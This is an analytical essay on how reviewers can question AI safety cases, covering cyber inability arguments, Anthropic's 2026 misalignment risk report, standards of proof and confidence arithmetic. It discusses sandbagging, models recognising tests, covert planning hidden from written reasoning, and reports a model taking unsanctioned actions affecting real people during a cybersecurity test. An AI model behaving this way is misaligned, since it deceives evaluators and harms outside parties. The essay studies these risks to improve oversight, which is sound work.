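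Suppose a developer fills in the template and reports that its model stayed below apprentice level on both sets of exercises. A reviewer first asks whether the testers brought out everything the model could do. Anyone who relies on a model's poor test results assumes that they did, so the reviewer needs no evidence of poor testing to ask. The developer produces a log showing that the testers tried many prompts, gave the model a web browser and other tools, and fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of success. They stopped when extra rounds brought little improvement, and an independent expert has read the transcripts.

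The reviewer objects that attackers may know techniques that the testers do not. The developer says it follows public leaderboards to learn of new ones, but people who discover a good technique may keep it to themselves, and a government may have a private database of software flaws to train on. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest a cautious threshold, so that attackers could improve a model somewhat without making it dangerous. The reviewer therefore asks how big that margin is and how much the score rose the last time somebody found a better technique. If the score rose by more than the margin, the developer has not answered the objection.

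Reviewers can also ask about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this, and a developer could reasonably have asked a reviewer for evidence before addressing the concern. By 2026 there is some evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in tests because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A model has to recognize a test in order to underperform only there, so the suspicion now has some basis, though none of this shows that any model has hidden its hacking skills.

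The developer replies that fine-tuning barely raised the score, and that a model would struggle to keep failing while its trainers pushed it to succeed. The reviewer answers that fine-tuning may not work if the examples suit the model badly, and the model may have a method the testers never thought of. The developer adds that the score fits the trend from smaller models in the same family, with no sign of the sudden jump in ability that resisting fine-tuning would require. That helps if the smaller models were not holding back too. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with human misuse. They may underestimate its relevance, since a model that fails a test on purpose and later helps a customer break into a network has undermined the misuse case as well.

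To show that the tests match real use, the developer cites experts who think the exercises resemble the steps of an attack. It also cites an experiment in which non-experts and apprentices tried the exercises with only an internet search to help them. The reviewer has several doubts:

- Volunteers in an experiment do not have a criminal's motives or constraints.
- The developer picked the exercises and had a commercial reason to pick ones that the model does badly.
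- Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may understate what the model can do when it combines the two.
- The developer may have counted only some kinds of harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which works through the same template, gives the example of a case that considers only monetary losses.

The reviewer also asks about skilled attackers. A model that can't turn a novice into an apprentice might still let an expert attack ten times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues also want further work on attacks that become larger or more frequent. Part of the difficulty is common to frontier safety cases. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that work on these cases examines a model's capabilities apart from any specific setting of use. In response, the developer can run more realistic trials or make a narrower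 claim.

Finally, the reviewer asks how long the result will stay valid. The developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency, so the reviewer wants to know how long these steps would take. In the version that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines, more than seven days could pass before the model goes offline because of delays between the steps. A timed drill would show how long the process takes better than a policy document would. Even a fast procedure depends on the company's willingness to use it, and Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it at all.

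After this exchange the developer might still defend a claim such as "With the techniques known in March, the model did not bring novices up to apprentice level on these exercises, and we will test it again by September." That claim is useful, but it is much weaker than the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For the strongest models of 2026, a reviewer could skip most of the questions and rebut the conclusion directly by pointing to the real systems that Claude models broke into during tests.

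### Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a much more ambitious argument. Its section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Roughly, a model is misaligned if something in its processing could affect what it does and is something a well-informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. Anthropic considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control.

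It then divides the risk into three kinds. Known misalignment is what Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

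The total is the sum over the three kinds. The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the eight claims that Anthropic uses to show that the factors are small. Some of these claims fit the six patterns better than others. Claims 5 and 6, for example, are control arguments, and "right process" is only the closest label for them.

| Anthropic's claim | Pattern | Strongest question |
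|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | Failed tests | Would a model that had them have revealed them in the tests? |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Earlier models, applied to current ones | Had Anthropic examined the most serious incidents? |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Mixed; see 3.1 to 3.4 | Are the four lines of evidence independent? |
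| 3.1. Experience with prior models suggests so. | Earlier models | Would anyone have noticed it in the prior models? |
| 3.2. So do experiments that produced misalignment on purpose. | Analogy | Does accidental misalignment look like the deliberate kind? |
| 3.3. The training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce it. | Right process | Could training have rewarded a fault that nobody saw? |
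| 3.4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely. | Failed tests | Does the model behave differently when it recognizes a test? |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. | Earlier models and failed tests | Did the tests include the situations that would trigger it? |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Right process | Would a serious attempt stand out from the misbehavior that staff already tolerate? |
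| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for pervasive misalignment. | Right process | If every earlier check had missed it, why would the safeguards catch it? |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient. | Expert judgment | Would an independent team produce the same list? |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low. | Expert judgment | Could a flaw planted for a limited purpose cause far greater harm? |

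Claim 1 matters most. A covert capability is an ability to get around the checks Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something without leaving traces in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly at such things in tests. But a model that was good at concealment might hide this ability during testing, so the tests are most informative about models that are not hiding anything. Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as a study of its internal workings, would be more useful against this objection than repeating the tests.

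In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through all eight claims and notes Anthropic's admission that many of the others would fail if Claim 1 were false. This weakens Claim 3 in particular. Its four sub-claims look like diverse evidence, and Yuan and Kelly's one critical question about such evidence is whether the items are independent. These are only partly independent. Anthropic infers that prior models had no severe pervasive misalignment from never having seen any, and it draws a similar inference from its alignment assessment. Both inferences fail if the models can hide what they are doing.

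Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had identified the same step in Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview, where Anthropic reasoned that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. A post on Redwood's blog calls this the reliability of the assessment. Anthropic could support its claim by giving auditors a mix of ordinary models and models that another team had secretly trained to misbehave, then publishing how many of each the auditors identified correctly.

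Anthropic made Claim 2 before it had studied an incident that bore directly on it. On August 4, ten days before Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test. In September Anthropic was still planning its own study of the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, found that the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. None of this was a catastrophe, so Claim 2 may well be true. Anthropic did allow for recent cybersecurity incidents in its overall rating, which it raised from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

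The objection to Claim 7 recalls the Warsaw crash, where the designers missed a hazard. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe and explains how it would handle each. But it drew up both the list and the precautions itself, and thezvi argues that success against dangers a company has prepared for is little evidence that it can handle one nobody foresaw. A fairer test would use threats that outsiders devised and Anthropic had not seen when it designed its safeguards.

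Anthropic also published Claude's review of the argument. This is an argument from expert opinion, but the expert is unusual because Claude is assessing models of its own family. Whether the review can be trusted depends on much the same evidence as the rest of the case. Claude did raise a substantive concern, that Anthropic's training may have influenced the measures used to judge the model.

### Who can ask and who can answer

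Anyone can ask a developer these questions, and some people outside the industry already do. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The congressman's staff had also asked for evidence other than transcripts. The office needed only Anthropic's public statements and its reply to ask how hard the company had looked and whether other sources agreed, but it would have needed access to the records to check the answers.

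Members of the public can most easily evaluate arguments from analogy and from expert judgment, because they can look up accident records, credentials and financial interests. They can also test older models that are still available. Anthropic's sub-claims about training are much harder for them to evaluate, and thezvi judged 3.2 and 3.3 especially hard to assess from outside.

Outside reviewers can go further, but how far depends on what the developer agrees to. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February report, the reviewers received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal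 version of its August report. They could look for gaps in the reasoning but could not check from that document alone whether the testers had tried hard enough. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Regulators are best placed to ask about added risk because they can collect estimates from companies that would not share them with one another. No single developer, however candid, can say how much risk the companies' small additions create in total.

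Four of the questions in the table can't be answered without insiders' help. Outsiders can retrain the model to look for hidden abilities only if the developer lets them. Only the developer knows in detail how training has changed since the last model. Only staff can say whether the people who approved a release had read the evidence, or whether the safety team had enough time. An outside reviewer can interview staff, but must consider what they could lose by answering frankly.

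Giving reviewers more access does not always help other readers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the inference themselves. They have to treat METR's conclusion as an argument from expert opinion, and the questions they can still ask are mostly about METR.

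## From objections to a verdict: standards of proof, defeaters and confidence

Two people can read the same safety case, hear the same objections and replies, and still disagree about whether to accept it. One may demand stronger proof, or care more about preventing harm than about the model's potential benefits. They may also disagree about which objections the developer has answered and how much doubt the unanswered ones should leave. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models of how standards and values affect a verdict. Safety engineers have mostly worked on tracking objections and measuring the remaining doubt.

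### Standards of proof

Courts require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages, so the same evidence can be enough for damages but not for a conviction. Carneades, the computer model of argument that sorts premises by who has to support them, can represent this difference. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, describe an audience by its assumptions and the weight, from 0 to 1, it gives each argument. An argument counts only if the audience assumes or accepts all of its premises and none of its exceptions.

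Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help amateurs break into a power grid. An audience gives a weight of 0.8 to the developer's test results and 0.4 to contrary evidence that a closely related model helped amateurs break into a practice network. The table applies Gordon and Walton's four standards to this claim.

| Standard | What the claim needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for it that counts | Met |
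| Preponderance of the evidence | The strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest against it | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, the strongest argument for it weighs more than α, and its lead is more than β | Met if α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, the strongest argument against it weighs less than γ | Not met if γ = 0.2 |

The values of α, β and γ here are only examples, since Gordon and Walton leave them to the rules of each proceeding. An audience that gave the contrary evidence a weight of 0.6 would still find for the developer on the preponderance of the evidence, but the lead would be too small to meet the clear and convincing standard. Under the strictest standard, more evidence of safety does not help the developer while the objection keeps its weight, so the developer has to answer the objection.

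Gordon and Walton compare the strongest argument on each side instead of adding up the weights of all the arguments, because arguments are rarely independent. Two witnesses who agree are usually more convincing than one, but not if they belong to a group whose members tend to confirm each other's false statements. They also reject translating standards of proof into probabilities, such as 0.51 for the preponderance of the evidence. In their view, people need argument most when they lack the statistics needed to calculate probabilities.

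The choice of standard is open to argument, as Walton and Gordon found when they compared two legal theories of presumption. In their example of the letter about broken lights, the man who fell might testify that he checks his mail every day and never received the letter. Any such evidence defeats the presumption that the letter arrived under the "bursting bubble" theory, but under the rival theory he has to show that it probably did not arrive.

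A reviewer faces the same choice when there is some evidence that a model recognizes tests. Under the bubble rule, that evidence reopens the question of what the model can do. This rule suits safety reviews better because the developer holds most of the records.

Industry standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. Unless a reviewer states the standard of proof along with the verdict, readers cannot tell whether a rejection means the model is probably dangerous or only that the developer has not shown it to be safe.

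### Audiences with different values

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about what to do. *Persuasion in Practical Argument* (Bench-Capon, 2003) models this by attaching a value to each argument and representing an audience as a ranking of values. *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) describes values as the social purposes that beliefs and actions promote. In the model, an argument defeats another that it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so the attack succeeds if both promote the same value or the audience has no preference.

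Suppose a company has to decide today whether to release a model, and its advisers offer two arguments:

- Release: "Release the model, because it will help defenders find and fix flaws in software." This promotes public benefit.
- Wait: "Hold the model back, because nobody has ruled out that it would help attackers." This promotes security.

The company cannot do both, so each argument attacks the other.

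| Audience | Wait's attack on Release | Release's attack on Wait | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks benefit above security | Fails | Succeeds | Release |
| Ranks security above benefit | Succeeds | Fails | Wait |

Neither audience has misunderstood anything. Doubling the developer's estimate of the benefits would not persuade the audience that puts security first, because the model doesn't allow a small loss in one value to be traded for a large gain in another. Real decision-makers do make such trades, so they are less stubborn than the model implies.

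New facts can still lead both audiences to the same verdict. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, because denying facts is wishful thinking. If realistic trials establish that the model gives attackers no useful help, that finding defeats Wait for both audiences, and both accept Release. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it however they rank the values, and "subjectively acceptable" if only some audiences do. A developer facing a regulator that puts security first therefore gains more from running better trials than from listing more benefits.

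But somebody has to decide what counts as a fact. An expert who suspects sandbagging will deny that the trials established anything, and the dispute is again about how much proof is enough. The model also describes what an audience can consistently accept given its values, but doesn't show that those values are right. For a regulator, the law may settle part of the ranking of values.

### Keeping track of objections

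Version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation standard added a "dialectic" extension, which lets a reviewer add a counter-argument to the developer's diagram, link it to the part it challenges, and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. This shows everyone where the disputes are, but *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) says that diagrams with this much detail quickly become unwieldy and hard to read.

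Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by counting the objections, or defeaters, that a developer has removed. The developer lists every defeater it can find and tries to remove each one. If it has removed i of n, its confidence is "i of n". fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that shows these counts on the diagram of the argument. In its example, the top goal is labelled 15/29 because the developer has removed 15 of 29 defeaters.

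A score of 15/29 does not mean that the goal is 52 percent likely to be true, because some defeaters matter far more than others and the count leaves out any that nobody has thought of. If a careful reviewer finds another, the score drops to 15/30 although the system is no less safe. A team that lists three easy defeaters and removes them all scores 3/3. A team can use the count to see how much work it has left, but the count is a poor way to compare safety cases.

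Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, aims for a justification so thorough that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" (quoted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). The developer first builds a logically sound argument, then the developer and outside critics search for defeaters, and finally somebody assesses any remaining doubts. An open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. So even if the developer has removed 28 of 29 defeaters, the case does not yet support its conclusion.

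The developer can close the last defeater by refuting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by judging the risk small enough to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. The third option is necessary because nobody can remove every doubt, but it also gives a developer under pressure a way to finish the case. Much depends on who decides whether a doubt is "credible" and whether the remaining risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend the method for decisions about frontier AI, and reviewers have since applied it to a safety case from Google DeepMind.

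This last step may be impossible to carry out properly for new kinds of cyberattack. The monitoring that the cyber template relies on may miss an unfamiliar attack, which leaves a residual doubt. Assurance 2.0 then requires the developer to estimate the risk from that doubt, but the developer cannot do so without knowing what the attacks would be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that developers might instead argue that society could withstand and recover from such attacks, which would be a different safety case with its own evidence.

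All these methods need a good record of each objection and why it was closed. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 requirements for such a record. Their Defeater Card has sections for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer is dealing with it. It also has a status, such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual". A card for sandbagging in the cyber case might list the test results as the challenged evidence and signs that the model recognized the tests as the reason for concern. It could also require staff to reopen the question whenever a new model recognizes tests more often.

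One of Gohar and colleagues' cards, about a drone that uses several sensors to detect other aircraft, shows how the format helps a reviewer. The safety argument was based on the assumption that more sensors would make detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card also lists radar clutter as a cause, which the fix would not address. By comparing the causes with the fix, a reviewer can see why the card's status is still "open".

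Gohar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could still misuse the cards by recording many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones, which they call "defeater hacking". They have not yet tested the cards with users.

### What a test result is worth

Once a reviewer has a list of doubts, probability can show how much each one matters. Let C be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and let E be the reassuring result that it failed a test of that ability. The likelihood ratio compares how probable E is if C is true with how probable it is if C is false:

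likelihood ratio = P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

The higher the ratio, the better the test separates safe models from dangerous ones. To update a belief, a reader converts it to odds and multiplies by the ratio. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the model lacks the ability has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the test 98 percent of the time. The amount a failure should shift this person's belief then depends on how often a model with the ability would also fail.

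| P(E\|not C) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in C after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05: an able model nearly always reveals its ability | 19.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.30: an able model might hold back | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| 1.00: an able model would certainly hold back | 0.98 | 0.80 |

These illustrative figures show how possible sandbagging weakens a test. An able model that always tried its best might fail 5 percent of the time through bad luck or bad prompting. If there is also a 26 percent chance that it would hold back, its total chance of failing rises to about 30 percent. After a failed test, the chance that the model is able anyway is then about 7 percent instead of 1.3 percent, more than five times as high. Sandbagging therefore matters even to someone who thinks it unlikely.

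Repeating the test helps little. If an able model that held back the first time would do so again, a second failure raises belief that the model lacks the ability only from 0.929 to 0.935. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the general rule that further evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence but unsurprising if the claim is true. A second failure on a similar test is unsurprising after the first, so a study of the model's internal workings could add more, provided that the model could not hide the ability from that study too.

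The verdict also depends on how confident people are in the claim before the test. Suppose an able model has a 30 percent chance of failing. After the same test, someone who began at 0.50 ends at 0.77, and someone who began at 0.99 ends at 0.997. If both require 0.95 to accept the claim, they reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on how good the test is. The second person had already met the requirement before seeing any evidence. Reviewers can make this visible by reporting how far the test moved them as well as where they ended up.

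### How doubts add up

A safety case usually needs several claims to be true at once. Suppose it needs five, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident of each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in all five together is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

Even if the five claims are not independent, the reviewer can set limits on how confident to be that all of them are true. Each claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 25 percent, and confidence in all five is at least 75 percent. That confidence can be as high as 95 percent if the claims would all fail together. A reviewer who accepts anything held with more than 90 percent confidence could therefore accept every claim in the case and still have good reason to reject the case.

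In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call these the product and sum-of-doubts calculations. Both calculations give a minimum level of confidence in the conclusion, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. For example, attackers may lack the skill to use a model ability that the testers missed.

Confidence in a claim is also different from any probability inside the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95 percent describes the forecaster's record, not the weather. A developer can make a bold claim, such as "no cyber risk", that readers will have little confidence in, or it can make a weaker claim about the probability of a given amount of harm and defend it better.

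For very rare disasters, doubt about the argument can matter far more than the risk the developer calculated. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident that a developer has met Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year, and thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The reviewer's overall estimate is then about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, so calculating an even smaller risk within the same argument would barely lower the estimate.

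### A probability for a cyber safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to do this kind of arithmetic on Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability argument. The researchers first estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template holds. They used the Delphi method, in which experts forecast over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned 40 roles such as economist and futurist.

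*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters on these questions, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It then put seven of the eight defeaters at between 62 and 73 percent, and the eighth, that models scheme and resist fine-tuning, at 19 percent. The researchers expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

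Ten runs gave similar figures, which the researchers count as an advantage over human panels. But copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven of the estimates are also so close together that they hardly help a developer decide which doubt to tackle first. The Metaculus questions had known answers, while nobody knows the true probability that, for example, evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure.

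The researchers did not calculate a probability for the whole safety case. They worked through the part that promises to take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, using made-up probabilities for its three main claims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day: 0.6.
- Staff revise the safety case within five more days: 0.9.
- The model goes offline within one day after that: 0.8.

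The argument also depends on four supporting assumptions, including one that no time passes between these steps. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which the researchers rounded up to 0. For this fragment to reach 95 percent confidence, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3 percent, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case.

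The exercise was hard partly because Assurance 2.0 provides no procedure for getting the starting probabilities from experts and no threshold for when evidence is strong enough. The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, although the same staff and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. It penalizes thoroughness too, because every extra claim a developer spells out adds doubt and lowers the total. Assessors may correct for this by hand, but then the result depends on their judgment again.

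People who work with safety cases are mostly unconvinced by numerical estimates of confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a set of interviews in which only one of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of quantitative methods, while 13 had negative ones. It still recommends quantifying confidence, mainly because producing the numbers exposes weaknesses in the argument.

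### Critics of numerical confidence

The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had already questioned whether such numbers mean anything. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined twelve methods, most of which used networks of conditional probabilities or a theory of evidence that separates disbelief from uncertainty. The inventors of a method usually presented one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed them slightly, and looked for implausible answers. They found some for nine of the methods. The papers on the other three contained no example they could adapt.

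Some of the methods hid missing or unfavorable evidence. Others gave different results depending on how the developer divided up the hazards. A simple average shows how both can happen. If a developer has complete evidence for 20 hazards and none for the twenty-first, the average confidence is 95 percent, although any competent engineer would stop and investigate the missing one. If the developer then splits one of the well-supported hazards into ten, the average rises to 97 percent, although the system is no safer. Graydon and Holloway found that the method by Duan and colleagues, which underlies fortiss' tool, was one of those that could hide missing or contrary evidence.

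Only two of the twelve methods came with any data from people. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about as much. The inventors may have used the same answers both to tune the method and to test it. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the method imitates students' judgments. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that a method would make assessments more accurate. This is evidence that the method appeals to experts, but little evidence that it works.

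Bloomfield and Rushby first replied that the criticisms should not apply to Assurance 2.0, because it calculates confidence only for arguments that have already passed a check for soundness and because its calculations are cautious. They also warned readers to use the results only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of a case. In 2025 they stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts calculations for general use, because the results were always very low and depended little on how an argument works.

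Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses a different formula for each way claims can support a conclusion. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts, so testing that leaves 5 percent doubt and code analysis that leaves 10 percent together leave 0.5 percent. If the claims cover separate hazards, it averages the doubts, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. For the seven-day shutdown, where every step has to work, Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old calculation, so the discouraging result for that fragment does not change.

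Some of the new results are odd. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5 percent confidence from testing and code analysis by their confidence that the two are independent and sufficient. If the second figure is 90 percent, the result is 89.5 percent, which is less than the 95 percent from testing alone. But if the only worry is that the two kinds of evidence overlap, adding the code analysis should not reduce confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence would give at least 95 percent.

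Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Weighting hazards by risk does deal with arbitrary splitting, because the pieces of a divided hazard share its original weight. But a weighted average can still hide a low-weight hazard with no evidence, so the method relies on the earlier soundness check to catch it. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a method's answers are trustworthy, and avoiding the known counterexamples does not meet that request.

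Refusing to use numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. To show that relying on numbers can also be dangerous, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. They recommend calculating confidence only after reviewers have checked the logic and pursued the objections. A developer that reports 95 percent confidence while a serious objection is still open has not followed their method.

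## Whether structured arguments and critical questions improve judgment

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to check the logic before calculating confidence helps only if reviewers can find the flaws in an argument. Argument schemes, critical questions and diagrams ought to make that easier, but very few experiments have tested whether they do. No published trial seems to have compared professional reviewers who used such a tool on safety cases with others who worked without it.

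Existing studies often fail to separate how many flaws reviewers find, how often their verdicts are right, and how confident they feel. Suppose reviewers judge 20 safety cases, of which 15 are sound. Unaided, they reject three of the five unsound cases and one sound one, so 17 of their verdicts are right. With a long list of critical questions, they reject all five unsound cases but also five sound ones, so only 15 verdicts are right. The list helps them find flaws but makes their verdicts less accurate overall. A regulator might still prefer it if passing an unsound case would be far worse than delaying a sound one. A change in the reviewers' confidence would not show whether the list had helped.

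### Flaws in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied how common bad reasoning is in real safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three cases, or the main diagrams from them, and marked every step they thought fallacious. They then met to agree on a final list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
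|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only eight of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, because the first safety case repeated one bad inference many times and Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But each reviewer also found a different pair of ambiguous passages in that case.

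The airspace case gives a rough idea of how much two careful reviewers can miss. Reviewer A found ten flaws, and Reviewer B found eight, including four of A's ten. If B found the same share of all the flaws, 40 percent, then there were about 20 in total, and the two reviewers together missed about six. This estimate assumes that all the flaws were equally easy to find and that everything the reviewers marked was really a flaw. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true, but the result is a good reason to use more than one reviewer.

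Some of the flaws were serious. The argument in the airspace case was that each region was safe and therefore the whole was safe. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to the next. Both reviewers noticed this omission. In the first case, four premises supported a claim that the training of flight crews was valid, but only one was relevant to validity. The other three were merely statements that somebody had specified parts of the training.

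Both reviewers thought the radioactive waste case was the most compelling, and Reviewer B found nothing wrong with it. Reviewer A noticed that the case gave no evidence for its claim to treat uncertainties conservatively and did not list the scenarios its expert panel had considered and excluded. Neither omission shows that the site is unsafe. Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and did not assess the systems, so their counts of flaws cannot show whether either reviewer would have reached the right verdict.

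They then combined five general lists of fallacies into one for safety engineers, with 33 fallacies in eight groups. A reviewer first identifies the kind of argument, such as a statistical one or an appeal to authority, and then looks up the fallacies listed for it. "Arguing from ignorance", for example, includes concluding that no other hazards exist because nobody knows of any, unless the developer can point to a thorough search. The list omits wishful thinking because an engineer is unlikely to write in a safety case that a claim is true because the company wants it to be. That makes sense for a list of faults in a text, but it leaves wishful thinking in the reader unaddressed.

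Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to test whether the list helps. Participants would mark which of a set of safety arguments were fallacious, and the researchers would compare the scores of participants with and without the list. This was the right experiment, and it would have counted false alarms as well as missed flaws. No results seem to have appeared in the twenty years since.

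In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose translating safety arguments into formal logic so that software can detect some of the fallacies on the list. If an argument concludes that a system is safe because its parts are safe, the software would check for a premise ruling out dangerous interactions between the parts. This could catch the mistake in the airspace case. But a developer could pass the check by adding the missing premise even if it were false, so a person would still have to verify it.

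Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formal logic would improve safety arguments enough to justify the expense, and points out that fewer people might be able to follow the arguments. A regulator who cannot read the notation is less able to object to them.

### What it would mean for a safety case to work

NASA funded the most direct attempt to determine whether assurance cases are worth having. An assurance case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but it can also cover other properties, such as security. The first report (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) describes twelve examples from different fields and reviews methods for evaluating such cases. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) examines seven claims that supporters make about them.

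*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarizes their verdicts, which were mostly favorable. The general claim that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable was "well-founded historically and by expert consensus". The verdicts were also favorable on the claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, cope with complex new technology and help to establish due diligence. The verdicts on two other claims were less favorable. Assurance cases organize information better than conventional methods, but their notation can make them hard to read. They may also offer an efficient route to certification, but only once an organization has experience with them.

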